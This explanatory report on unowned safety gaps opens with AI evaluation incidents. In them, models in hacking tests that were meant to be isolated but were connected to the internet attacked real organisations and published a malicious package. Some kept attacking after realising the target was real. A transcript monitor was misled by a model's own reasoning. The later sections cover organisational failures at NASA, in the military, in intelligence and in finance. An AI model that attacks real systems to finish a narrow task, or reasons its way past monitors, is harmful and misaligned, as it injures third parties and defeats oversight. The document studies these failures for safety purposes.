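Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. It found three incidents across six runs, four of which attacked the same organisation. That is about one run in 23,500, but it doesn't measure how often a model with a live connection attacks somebody, because the total may include many runs in properly sealed environments.

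The search also missed the January incident, which Anthropic found while gathering transcripts to share with METR. That brought the total to seven runs. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

### What each company relied on

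Anthropic relied on Irregular's environments to contain its models. To measure the models' full ability, it ran them without the filters that its public products use, which it acknowledges is "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained". Anthropic also assumed that the models had no internet access and told them so in its prompt, which gave them a reason to treat any real company they reached as part of the exercise.

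Irregular's assumptions are less clear. Its chief executive, Dan Lahav, told Bloomberg in November that a misunderstanding had kept the "isolation guards" from being set up as intended for these tests. Anthropic also blames a misunderstanding between the two companies, but neither has explained it. If Irregular thought these tests were supposed to have internet access, as some hacking tests are, the companies had miscommunicated. If each company expected the other to check the connection, nobody was responsible for checking it.

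Either company could have caught the mistake. Anthropic lists several checks that might have done so:

- testing every route to the internet before the evaluation began
- monitoring the logs while it ran
- reviewing the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly afterwards

Trying to load a public web page from inside the environment might have been enough to show that it wasn't isolated. There was also time to intervene, since each of the seven runs involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Irregular told Calcalist that thousands of tests can run for days, so people could hardly watch them all. But a program could have raised an alarm when a supposedly isolated machine contacted the outside world. Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but generally it only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

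The discovery depended on luck, because it was OpenAI's disclosure of an unrelated breach that prompted Anthropic to search its records and tell Irregular what it had found. Irregular then told the other developers, presumably because of Anthropic's warning. Meta told Calcalist that it learned of its incident only from Irregular. The two victims that Anthropic had reached by 30 July hadn't noticed anything either. One defence did work at the time, as the public registry where Claude had published its malicious package automatically removed it after about an hour.

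On 10 August, Casar asked Anthropic whether anyone there or at Irregular had seen unusual network traffic before 23 July, whether anyone had collected the network logs, and who was responsible for reviewing them. He repeated the questions on 2 September, complaining that Anthropic's reply had not addressed them. He also pointed out that nothing in the reply suggested Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

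His question about the logs is the best way to tell whether this problem was unowned. If somebody was supposed to review them and didn't, the problem had an owner who neglected it. If nobody was, each company was relying on a check that neither was making. Irregular built the environments, so it owned the isolation. From what the companies have published, nobody seems to have been responsible for checking Irregular's work, but their contracts might show otherwise.

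### One mistake, four customers

When four developers use the same tester, one mistake can expose them all. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tester has a 1% chance of leaving its environments open. If each developer used a different tester, and the testers' mistakes were independent, the chance that all four would be exposed would be 0.01⁴, or one in 100 million. If they shared a tester that made the same mistake for everyone, the chance would be 1%.

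Sharing a tester also lowers the chance that at least one developer would be exposed. With four separate testers, that chance is 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 3.9%, compared with 1% for a shared one. A shared tester can also warn all its customers as soon as one of them finds a fault. The developers may not have much choice. Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* (2026) cites a CNBC report that only a small number of organisations can run advanced hacking tests on AI models.

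Irregular was also in the best position to tell the public that the incidents had a common cause. It said early on that the Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta incidents were the same issue. But when Martin asked whether other clients were affected, a spokesperson replied only that the investigation was continuing and that there were "no current open issues" (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). Irregular had told the affected developers in late July, so it presumably knew about Google's incident by then. It may have owed Google confidentiality, but the public didn't learn of Google's involvement until September, about seven weeks after Anthropic's disclosure.

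Constantin argues that four companies losing control of four models would be evidence of what AI can do, but that one misconfigured environment is a problem with managing suppliers. This fairly corrects coverage that counted each disclosure as a new kind of escape. However, although the connection made the attacks possible, the models still carried them out.

### A mistake by the tester or a fault in the models?

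On 30 July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". Based on statements in the models' written reasoning, it accepted that they had mostly believed they were in a simulation. It was encouraged that its newest model, the internal research model, had stopped once it realised its target was real.

On 31 August, Anthropic described the same incidents as an operational security failure combined with two alignment issues: motivated reasoning about whether the internet was real, and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. In September it withdrew the July explanation, conceding that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said.

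The September assessment has better evidence behind it. Anthropic restarted its models from points partway through the incidents and changed the information in front of them:

- **Mythos 5**, which published the malicious package, behaved much the same when the researchers made it clearer that the internet was real. It stood down only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model, shown individual pieces of the same evidence without the preceding conversation, were much more likely to recognise a real system.
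- **The internal research model** continued its attack in most of the reruns, so its decision to stop may have been lucky. This removes much of the reason for Anthropic's optimism in July.
- **Opus 4.7** had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that it was allowed to attack it. It went ahead much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

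Anthropic still believes that the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended, so the operational explanation was incomplete rather than wrong. If an open connection had been the only fault, Irregular and the staff who run evaluations could have fixed it without alignment researchers. But Anthropic's alignment tests before release had never included a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real. Its researchers have now added one.

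The assessment also found a problem with relying on several layers of defence. Anthropic tested a monitor that reviews transcripts after the event, and it flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. The model's written reasoning had led the monitor, itself an AI model, to treat the environment as simulated. When the researchers removed that reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. The monitor depended on the model's own description of its actions, so it was not an independent layer. Anthropic's newer monitors, which block actions as they happen, caught the behaviour reliably.

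Irregular has said much less about what went wrong. According to Bloomberg, Lahav published an 11,000-word post in August about the future of AI security that didn't address the technical details. Irregular's spokesperson emphasised that the incidents involved no sandbox escape and no "sophisticated cyber action". Martin thinks this conflicts with Anthropic's statement that Mythos 5 went to "extensive lengths". Both descriptions can be accurate, because the model was very persistent but used fairly simple methods.

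In November, Bloomberg reported that Lahav attributed the incidents to human error and time pressures. He said the cause was a faulty configuration, not models subverting the safeguards, and that the "very straightforward" fix took less than a day. Such a quick fix makes the long delay harder to excuse. The fault had existed since at least January, but it couldn't be fixed until someone noticed it.

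### New rules for testers

Anthropic has asked every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards against hacking to commit to a set of practices. By default, the test environment must have no internet connection and be able to reach only the model. Before an evaluation, the tester should have the model look for ways out of the environment, under close human supervision. During the evaluation, a monitor should watch the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If the model exceeds its permitted scope, the monitor should alert a person and end the exercise.

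The prompt must also state what the model may attack, in the form of instructions. "You should not access the internet" replaces "You do not have internet access". This is a good change. The old wording became false if someone had left a connection open, which is when the model most needed guidance, while the new instruction still applies in that case.

The rules are less specific about who checks the tester. Anthropic wants the isolation verified before every evaluation but doesn't say whether its own staff or the tester should do it. It assigns most of the other checks to testers. In July it promised more rigorous assurance work with its vendors and said it would approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible. If that means Anthropic's staff will test each environment themselves, it is now clear who is responsible for the check, but if Anthropic only collects assurances from testers,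 it still relies on them in much the same way.

Some hacking tests also need the internet. Lahav and the UK's AI Security Institute, which had its own incident with internet access switched on, argue that controlled access may be the best way to test some models. Anthropic allows exceptions and says it will work with testers to check whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that exceeds its scope.

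METR has agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period in which they occurred. It appears not to have published its findings by early November. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, carried out a different and much lighter review for METR. They relied solely on Anthropic's internal August Risk Report, so their review can't settle what happened between Anthropic and Irregular. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it, but made no redactions. METR's November report on how Anthropic uses AI in its research is also separate from the investigation, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

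### Eleven months without a filter

A safeguard can also go unchecked inside a single company. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a failure that Anthropic disclosed in its August Risk Report. In May 2025, the company first released models with filters that stop them from helping anyone make a biological weapon. Until April 2026, however, the filters did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to the models and give feedback. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges.

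The cause was a setting meant only for internal use, which turned off both the blocking of dangerous requests and the logging that would have recorded them for review. The logs would have shown no alerts from the contractors, just as they would have if the filters had been working and nobody had asked for anything dangerous. A safety case for a chat assistant has to rule out forgotten routes like this one.

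Screening the contractors could have provided some protection, but Anthropic left this to outside vendors, many of which had no process that could stop even the less capable attackers Anthropic was worried about. Anthropic concedes that such an attacker could probably have got a job with a vendor.

The Next Web doesn't name a team that was responsible for making sure the filters covered the contractors. The best clue is Anthropic's admission that its February Risk Report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". If the people assessing the company's risks hadn't thought of this route, the company probably hadn't assigned anyone to check it. That differs from two teams each believing the other was checking it, although the filter team and the platform team may both have thought the filters ran everywhere.

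After finding the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything the contractors had written and flag harmful biological content. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from deliberate attempts to test the models, and 62 came from neither. Staff read those 62 and 30 randomly chosen test transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations might have had both harmless and harmful uses.

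This is reassuring if Sonnet 5 flagged the dangerous conversations. Reading the flagged transcripts shows how many were false alarms, but not how many dangerous ones the model missed. To estimate that, staff would need to read a sample of the unflagged transcripts, and The Next Web doesn't mention them doing so. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. Even so, it now rates the risk its models posed in February as low, up from its original rating of very low.

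### How far two cases can take the argument

The filter failure shows that responsibility can be unclear even without a contract between two companies. In both cases, people relied on a safeguard but had no routine test that would fail if it was off. Such tests would have taken little effort. Someone could have tried to load a web page from Irregular's environment, or used a contractor's account to send a request that the filters should block.

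Naming an owner might not have been enough, since Irregular was responsible for building isolated environments and still left them open. The cases also don't show that every such failure involves a problem nobody owned. Anthropic may have had someone responsible for filter coverage who missed the contractors.

They are even weaker evidence of how common these failures are. The four companies' disclosures count as one case because they all resulted from the same mistake. Anthropic also appears in both cases partly because it searched its records and published what it found. The Next Web notes that no competitor has published anything comparable about its own safeguards, which could mean that competitors have better safeguards, haven't looked for failures, or haven't disclosed what they found. Anthropic concluded from the filter failure that it is now more likely to have other, similar problems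 that it doesn't know about.

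## What have failures between agencies and teams in other fields shown?

Spaceflight, the armed forces, intelligence and financial regulation have all had disasters in which none of the capable organisations involved did something that needed doing. After the worst ones, official investigators could question staff and read internal documents, which outsiders can seldom do at AI companies. Responsibility broke down differently in each of the four cases below.

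### A spacecraft and two units of force

In September 1999, NASA lost Mars Climate Orbiter, a weather satellite, as it arrived at Mars. Lockheed Martin had built the spacecraft and looked after it in flight, while navigators at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) plotted its course.

The navigators had to allow for small pushes from the spacecraft's thrusters, which Lockheed Martin's ground software reported in a file. A written specification required newton-seconds, but the file used pound-seconds. A pound of force is about 4.45 newtons, so the navigators' program counted only about 22% of each push.

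The two Mars Climate Orbiter teams had agreed to use metric units, according to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), but one team's file used English units, and the navigators assumed that it followed the specification. An early announcement, NASA JPL's *Mars Climate Orbiter Team Finds Likely Cause of Loss*, attributed the loss to the teams' use of different units, which gave the impression that they had never agreed on one. Comparing the two teams' documents would not have revealed the error, because the documents matched. An end-to-end test of the software could have revealed it, but the investigators found no sign that anyone had run one.

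The navigators also didn't know that engineers had dropped a plan to flip the spacecraft every day. The spacecraft had a solar panel on only one side, so sunlight tended to turn it, and the flips were meant to cancel this effect. Without them, the thrusters had to correct the turning 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators expected.

The spacecraft arrived about 170 km too low. If the error grew in proportion to the number of thruster firings, the spacecraft would have been only 12 to 17 km too low had the thrusters fired as often as the navigators expected. It would then have passed more than 200 km above Mars, and it could survive at any altitude above about 80 km.

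| Date of estimate | Estimated closest approach to Mars |
|---|---|
| 8 September, when planning the last course correction | 226 km |
| The week after that correction | 150–170 km |
| About an hour before arrival | As low as 110 km |
| After the loss, with the units corrected | 57 km |

The navigators had noticed a problem with the thruster data in April. They discussed it by email instead of filing a formal problem report, which would have made the issue harder to drop. The spacecraft calculated the thrusters' pushes correctly and sent the results to Earth, but the navigators learned this only long after launch. On 27 September, four days after the loss, they met the spacecraft engineers to discuss the discrepancies, and the teams had the explanation within two days.

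NASA (2000), a second report by the same investigators, examined the mission's management. When they asked who the mission manager was, people hesitated, and one replied that the flight operations manager was acting like one without the title. During the flight, there was no mission systems engineer to connect the navigators with the spacecraft team. NASA had cut the mission's staff and budget under a policy called "Faster, Better, Cheaper", in effect saving money on the people who coordinate between teams.

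The investigators recommended checking all the data that passed between the two teams and appointing an overall manager for Mars Polar Lander, a sister mission due to land within a month. NASA lost that spacecraft too. A JPL review concluded that the lander's software had probably registered the jolt of the legs unfolding as a landing and shut off the engines in mid-air. Engineers knew from tests that the legs could produce such false signals, but the software's requirements didn't mention them. Checking the units of measurement could not have caught this, because the information was lost at a different boundary, between the leg tests and the software requirements.

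### Two helicopters that several people were tracking

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. The fighters were enforcing a ban on Iraqi flights. The crew of an American AWACS radar plane knew the helicopters were in the area, but nobody on the crew told the fighter pilots, who didn't know, even when the pilots twice reported unknown aircraft.

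GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by the US Congress's audit agency, shows how the job was divided among many people. The daily flight schedule did not give the helicopters' flight times. On the AWACS radar plane, one controller handled friendly aircraft travelling to and from the zone, another handled those inside it, and a surveillance team identified aircraft that did not belong to the operation. The helicopters and fighters used different radio frequencies, so the helicopter crews couldn't hear the fighter pilots discussing them.

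An officer on the AWACS could have ordered the fighters to stop. The commander of the air forces told investigators that this officer lacked the authority, but other witnesses and the written orders contradicted him.

The two pilots may also have relied on each other. Each flew past the helicopters once and saw them for only a few seconds. The lead pilot asked his wingman to confirm that they were Iraqi, and the wingman answered "Tally two". The wingman later said he meant only that he could see two helicopters. Air Force investigators thought the lead pilot had reasonably taken this as confirmation, but a military judge concluded that he had probably announced the attack before hearing the answer.

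In *Friendly Fire* (2000), Scott Snook, an army officer who studied organisations, proposed a broader explanation he called "practical drift", the gradual separation of what a unit does from what its written rules require. Each unit adapts the rules to its own work, which does little harm while the units rarely meet. When they do meet, each expects the others to follow the original rules. The written rules required fighters to search the zone before any other aircraft entered it, so the fighter pilots had no reason to expect friendly aircraft there. The helicopters were already inside when the fighters arrived.

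The operation's record fits this explanation. Its crews had flown more than 50,000 hours over 1,000 days without a major accident, so their habits seemed safe. But an Air Force task force concluded that the shootdown was not a sign of a larger problem. It blamed the AWACS crew for failing to give the pilots an accurate picture and the pilots for misidentifying their target.

The military acted on both views. It retrained the AWACS crews, put the helicopters' flight times on the daily schedule, gave the helicopters radios that could reach the fighters and painted white stripes on their rotor blades. It also made commanding the air forces one colonel's only job. These changes addressed the failure directly, but a team that reviewed the operation in October 1995 made 166 further recommendations.

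### Intelligence that nobody had to put together

In late 1999, the National Security Agency (NSA) intercepted communications that mentioned men called Khalid, Nawaf and Salem. Its analysts suspected that two of them belonged to an "operational cadre". *Foresight—and Hindsight*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's report on the 2001 attacks, describes what happened next.

Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, American agencies failed to combine what they knew about two of the hijackers, Nawaf al Hazmi and Khalid al Mihdhar. The CIA followed the men in Asia in January 2000 but lost them in Bangkok, and both flew to Los Angeles. The CIA knew that Mihdhar had an American visa but did not put him on a watchlist or tell the FBI, which was responsible for countering terrorism inside the United States. The NSA could have found Hazmi's full name in its own database, but it saw its job as answering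 other agencies' requests, so it "waited to be asked". With the name, the State Department would have found that both men had obtained their visas in the same city at almost the same time.

When the Commission asked who should have managed the case, the CIA's head of operations said everyone involved was responsible. The head of the agency's al Qaeda unit at the time did not think it was his job to tell others what to do. Neither official named anyone responsible for noticing that the search had stopped.

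An earlier memo had failed in much the same way. In December 1998, George Tenet, who directed the CIA and nominally led the other intelligence agencies, wrote about the fight against al Qaeda: "We are at war." The NSA's director thought the memo applied only to the CIA. CIA officials thought it was meant for the other agencies and that they were already doing all they could.

The Commission did not claim that better coordination would have prevented the attacks. It thought that putting the two men on a watchlist probably would not have been enough, because neither was a pilot and al Qaeda adapted when some of its members failed to enter the country. The agencies' structure made cooperation less likely but not impossible, since they had shared information widely in the last weeks of 1999, after arrests in Jordan and at the Canadian border made the threat of terrorism concrete.

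### A regulator out of its depth

The American insurance group AIG needed a government rescue in September 2008, largely because its Financial Products unit had sold credit default swaps, contracts that pay the buyer if a loan or bond fails. AIG had modelled the chance that the underlying loans would fail, but gave too little attention to the cash it would owe its customers if the contracts merely lost market value. When the contracts lost value, AIG could not raise the cash.

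In theory, a regulator supervised the whole group. ProPublica's *Was AIG Watchdog Not Up to the Job?* explains that AIG had bought a small savings bank about nine years earlier, which put the group's parent company under the Office of Thrift Supervision, a regulator that mainly supervised savings banks. The Office of Thrift Supervision (2010) put the bank's assets at $1.1 billion, while the whole group had more than $1 trillion before the crisis. In 2007, GAO found that the regulator lacked the expertise it needed.

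Other authorities could do little or relied on the Office of Thrift Supervision. A federal law had barred state insurance regulators from regulating the swaps, according to Insurance Journal's (2011) summary of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's findings. In January 2007, European regulators gave the office authority over AIG's overseas operations as well, relying on expertise that GAO found it didn't have.

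According to Risk.net's report *US regulation*, the regulator argued that it could do little about AIG's Financial Products unit because the market in credit derivatives was unregulated. This is partly fair, but the regulator did have some power over the company. In a March 2008 letter quoted in Claims Journal's *AIG Had Early Warning from Government Regulators on Risk, Says House Chairman* (2008), it criticised AIG's oversight of the unit, but by then AIG had already sold the contracts that would ruin it. The Inquiry Commission also found that the regulator had not understood its responsibility to oversee the entire company.

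The Office of Thrift Supervision was nominally responsible for overseeing AIG's swaps. This may have been worse than having no regulator responsible, if it reassured people who would otherwise have examined the swaps themselves. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 abolished the office, divided its work among other regulators and brought most swaps under regulation. It also created a council of financial regulators to look for risks that cross their jurisdictions.

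### Why people divide work better than they join it

Chip Heath and Nancy Staudenmayer offer a psychological explanation in *Coordination Neglect* (2000). They argue that people planning a task concentrate on dividing it up and neglect putting the parts together. When something goes wrong, people tend to improve a single part, perhaps by buying better technology, even if the problem is how the parts fit together. Specialists also communicate too little and underestimate how hard it is for others to understand them.

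Their paper draws on earlier experiments and company histories and includes no new test, but later research supports part of its argument. In a 2012 study by Bradley Staats, Katherine Milkman and Craig Fox, pairs of people took 36 minutes on average to build a Lego figure, while teams of four took 52 minutes. The larger teams used 208 minutes of labour, compared with 72 for the pairs, and were more overoptimistic about how quickly they would finish. Few people can work on a Lego figure at once, so a large engineering project may not lose as much efficiency when people are added.

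In a 1990 experiment by Elizabeth Newton, people tapped out the rhythms of well-known songs and predicted that listeners would recognise half of them. Listeners recognised 3 out of 120. The tappers could hear the tune in their heads and struggled to imagine how the taps sounded without it. Mars Climate Orbiter's navigators may have had a similar problem when the spacecraft team did not understand the concerns they raised.

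The sociologist Diane Vaughan emphasised structure more than psychology. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she examined why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 despite engineers' doubts about the seals in its booster rockets. She uses the term "structural secrecy" for the way an organisation's divisions and procedures keep people from understanding what others know, even when nobody is hiding anything. Reports on the seals became shorter at each stage of NASA's reviews, and the doubts got less attention. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters argued against launching in the cold. Managers who heard them considered the question settled and did not tell the officials with the final say about the objections.

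If Vaughan is right, sharing more documents may not help much, because busy people will still read summaries. Her theory is less useful for predicting which organisation will miss the next warning, because every large organisation has structural secrecy.

In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands" in assigning responsibility after a failure. When many officials contribute to a decision, it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for it. He proposed judging each official by what they contributed, what they knew and whether they could have acted differently, rather than always blaming the person at the top or blaming everyone.

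The Black Hawk case shows how difficult this is. According to GAO, an official familiar with the investigation counted more than 130 separate mistakes. The Air Force investigated 14 officers and court-martialled one, who was acquitted. Much of the reason for having AWACS controllers was to prevent pilots from misidentifying aircraft. Yet the officer examining the AWACS crew advised against charging them with negligent homicide, reasoning that the pilots' misidentification was an independent act that the crew could not have foreseen.

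Thompson later proposed holding people responsible in advance for how they design an organisation and its oversight. For problems that nobody owns, this is more suitable than looking for someone to blame, because people can act on it before anyone is harmed.

### Did the reforms work?

After the 2001 attacks, Congress created the Department of Homeland Security in 2002 from all or part of 22 agencies. In 2004, it created a Director of National Intelligence and a National Counterterrorism Center, broadly as the Commission had proposed.

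The 9/11 Commission's *How to Do It?* (2004) observed that the rush to fight terrorism had in some ways made coordination harder. Several agencies had set up their own centres for analysing threats, and there were too few experts to staff them all. The Commission proposed a new centre that would plan joint operations and assign tasks to each agency. It also wanted the centre's head to have a say in choosing who ran the agencies' counterterrorism units, because it feared the post would otherwise have "great nominal authority and little real power".

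On Christmas Day 2009, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab tried to blow up an airliner as it approached Detroit. His father had warned the American embassy in Nigeria the month before, and American intelligence agencies had other clues. In 2010, the Senate's intelligence committee identified 14 points of failure. It found that no agency saw itself as responsible for tracking and identifying all terrorist threats, even though Congress had created the National Counterterrorism Center to bring together intelligence on those threats.

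The reforms had still improved access to information. In 2000, the CIA had not told the FBI about Mihdhar's visa. A White House review of the 2009 attempt found that analysts at the CIA and the new centre had access to the relevant information but failed to connect it. As in the earlier case, nobody took charge.

The Director of National Intelligence had a similar problem with authority. The 2004 law protected the departments' existing powers, and many intelligence agencies remained part of the Defense Department. In 2008, the director's own inspector general found that many employees, including senior ones, could not clearly explain what the director's office was for. The following year, the director tried to choose some of the senior American intelligence representatives abroad, whom the CIA had previously chosen. The CIA objected, and the White House took its side.

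A merger can change how work is divided between teams, as it did when the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) joined the Department of Homeland Security. FEMA had handled both preparing for disasters and responding to them, but after the merger, officials began moving its preparedness work elsewhere. The government's response to Hurricane Katrina in August 2005 was disastrous. In 2006, Congress returned most of the preparedness work to FEMA and restricted the department's power to take it away again.

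The merger also divided immigration and customs work in a new way, which separated some officers from colleagues whose help they needed. One agency now guarded the border, while another investigated crimes and detained people inside the country. In 2005, the department's inspector general found that the two agencies coordinated poorly, for example over detaining people whom border officers had caught.

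These evaluations don't show that the reorganisations were a mistake. The United States has not had another attack on the scale of 2001, but the government also hardened cockpit doors, fought wars and spent far more on intelligence, so nobody can say how much the new offices contributed. GAO put the merger that created the Department of Homeland Security on its list of high-risk programmes in 2003, and parts of the department's management were still on the list twenty years later. A merger of this size takes a long time, and new gaps can open in the meantime.

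Replacing AIG's regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision, did not guarantee good supervision either. The Federal Reserve, which had far more expertise, was one of Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors when the bank failed in 2023. The Federal Reserve's own review found that its staff had not fully appreciated the bank's weaknesses and had been too slow to make the bank fix the ones they found.

### What can AI developers and governments learn?

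Inquiries mostly study failures, which makes it hard to tell whether unclear responsibility causes them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of projects fail and that responsibilities were unclear in 90% of the failures. If they were also unclear in 90% of the successes, a project with unclear responsibilities would be no more likely to fail than any other. If they were unclear in only 30% of the successes, its chance of failing would be

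(0.05 × 0.9) ÷ (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.3) ≈ 14%

An inquiry can establish the 90% figure for failures, but seldom the corresponding figure for successes. NASA's second report drew on seven other failure investigations and some successful missions, which is better than studying one accident but still not a fair sample.

Hindsight also makes gaps look more obvious than they were. In experiments by Baruch Fischhoff in the 1970s, people who knew how a historical event had turned out judged that outcome more likely than others did, even when he asked them to ignore what they knew. Richard Clarke, the White House's counterterrorism chief, told the 9/11 Commission that a warning of a suicide hijacking would have been one of tens of thousands, probably more. Someone investigating an AI disaster will easily find an email warning of it, but may not count how many similar warnings came to nothing.

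Even careful investigators make mistakes about who did what. GAO found that the head of the Air Force's inquiry was wrong to say that the fighters failed to identify the helicopters electronically because the helicopters were using an incorrect code. The inquiry also left out the fighter pilots' duty to report unknown aircraft to the officer on the AWACS.

The biggest difference from AI is that the missing work was usually well understood. Any engineer could convert pounds to newtons, and the NSA knew how to search its own database, so whoever was given the job could do it. Somebody in charge of an AI email assistant may discover that it is vulnerable to prompt injection, but nobody has invented a complete fix. AIG is a closer parallel, because supervising it required expertise that the responsible regulator lacked.

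The case for testing the assembled system holds despite these objections. An end-to-end test can be worth running even if it catches only an occasional error, so the case doesn't depend on how often unclear responsibility causes disasters. Testers also don't need to foresee the specific error. The orbiter's teams could have caught the unit error without suspecting it, by comparing the file with a thruster firing whose effect they already knew. In 2026, AI companies wrongly believed that some evaluation environments were isolated, and a routine attempt to load a web page would have exposed the mistake.

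There is also a good case for putting one person in charge of each important problem that crosses teams, with the power to demand work from all of them. The evidence for this is weaker because the inquiries didn't compare similar cases with and without such a person. The experience of the Director of National Intelligence suggests checking whether the person really has this power by seeing what happens when a team refuses. If an AI company's product team can decline the safety lead's request to delay a launch, the lead doesn't have the authority to solve the problem.

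A government that creates an AI agency, or a company that merges its safety and security teams, should first list what each existing group does for the others. Someone has to take over each of those tasks before the old arrangement ends. If the new body has to supervise technology it doesn't yet understand, other authorities should keep their powers until it has hired people who do.

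## Why do publishing, funding and credit leave these problems unworked?

A company can assign a problem to an employee, but university researchers mostly choose their own. They need work they can publish, get funded and show to a hiring committee, and work on a problem between two fields may fail to meet one or more of these needs.

Suppose a security researcher and an alignment researcher want to measure how a developer's safety case changes if thieves might steal the model's weights. They would take a published safety case, estimate how likely various thieves are to succeed, retrain an open-weight model as a stand-in for the stolen one, and report the resulting risk as a range. The developer could use the range to decide how to split its money between improving filters and protecting the weights. But the project would include no new attack, defence or training method.

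### Which conference would take the paper?

Computer scientists publish mainly at conferences, which rely on reviewers from their own field. The project involves both safety and security, as Lin and colleagues distinguish them, so reviewers at an AI conference might tell the pair to try a security conference, and reviewers there might recommend an AI conference.

The best measurements of separation between research communities concern a different boundary, the one between AI safety and AI ethics (the study of harms such as bias and surveillance). In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at 12 venues, mostly AI and language-processing conferences. Among authors with at least two of these papers, 83.1% of co-authorship links joined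 two people from the same field, a measure called homophily. In a network of papers linked by shared authors, homophily was 71.2%.

The 83.1% needs some unpacking. Roytburg and Miller also give separate figures, 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers. A link between the fields counts once in the overall figure but lowers both of the separate ones. For each such link, the separate figures imply 0.735 ÷ 0.265 ≈ 2.77 links within safety and 0.682 ÷ 0.318 ≈ 2.14 within ethics, so the overall figure should be

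(2.77 + 2.14) ÷ (2.77 + 2.14 + 1) ≈ 83.1%

This matches the published number, so the calculation apparently had only two categories of author. Yet 51% of the authors in the network had worked on both subjects, judging by the keywords in their papers. Roytburg and Miller must have either left out these authors' links or assigned each author to one subject. Even if authors had formed links without regard to field, about half of them would have joined two people from the same field.

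The separation between safety and ethics researchers looks milder on another measure. Five or fewer co-authorship steps linked 16.9% of the possible pairs of a safety researcher and an ethics researcher. That is less than the 21.5% Roytburg and Miller found when they shuffled the labels, but more than the 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers linked this way.

This is indirect evidence of a separation between safety and security. The 12 venues include a small conference on secure machine learning but none of the four leading security conferences. Roytburg and Miller also told the language model that work on traditional cybersecurity threats is not AI safety, so it would probably have rejected a paper on stealing model weights. Some security research was still included because jailbreaking and prompt injection were among the safety keywords. *Whose Safety?* (2026) analyses 69,290 papers from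 ten venues and also leaves out the security conferences. People who map AI safety research evidently don't expect to find much of it there, which is a small sign that the two fields are separate.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, analyzed the content of 3,555 papers on AI safety or AI ethics and classed 95.4% as disengaged from the other field. They describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but a paper also got this label if it never mentioned the other field, and a paper on a narrow technical question might have no reason to mention it. A language model scored the papers. Its agreement with the researchers was only moderate at first, and improved after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own answers.

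None of the 59 papers in the study that connected AI ethics and AI safety dealt with robustness against attackers. Among the papers that did not connect the two fields, about 20% did, and at that rate one would expect about 12 of the 59. The connections were mostly about values, such as whose preferences a model should learn. On this evidence, people who bridge AI ethics and AI safety are not also bridging AI safety and security.

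Other evidence suggests that safety and security are closer than these studies imply. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Hot research topics in AI and cybersecurity* lists "Security and Safety of Language Models" as a single cluster, one of the 50 fastest growing on the Observatory's research map. The map groups papers by citations, as CSET's *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* explains, so the papers in a cluster draw on the same literature. *Chasing Shadows* (2025), a review of language-model papers at leading security and software engineering conferences, found 14 papers from 2023 and 2024 on the safety of generative AI.

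Security conferences are also publishing much more research on AI. *Four decades of security and privacy research* (Demir, Böttger and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 13,000 papers from 11 security venues. The number of papers on the security of machine learning rose from 68 in 2020 to 173 in 2023, making it the leading area. These conferences also seem open to outsiders, since the median author had published research over 11 years but had published at these venues in only one of those years.

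A paper on jailbreaks would therefore have a choice of conferences. The weight-theft project would be harder to publish, because half of it concerns how a company argues that its product is safe, which isn't a standard subject at either kind of conference. It might do best in the position-paper tracks that two of the main AI conferences have opened since 2024, though a position paper often earns less credit than an ordinary one.

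### Would reviewers see a contribution?

Reviewers look for novelty, which is easier to show with an attack than with a defence. An attack only has to break one system under favourable conditions, while a defence has to survive many attacks without making the system much less useful. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, argues that this difference rewards researchers for finding vulnerabilities rather than fixing them.

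To test this, Zhang took 16 survey papers on AI security and sorted the papers they cited into 644 attacks and 518 defences, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. The ratio was 2.10 to 1 for papers from security venues and 1.12 to 1 for those from AI venues. Several leading AI conferences had slightly more defences than attacks, although computer vision conferences had far more attacks.

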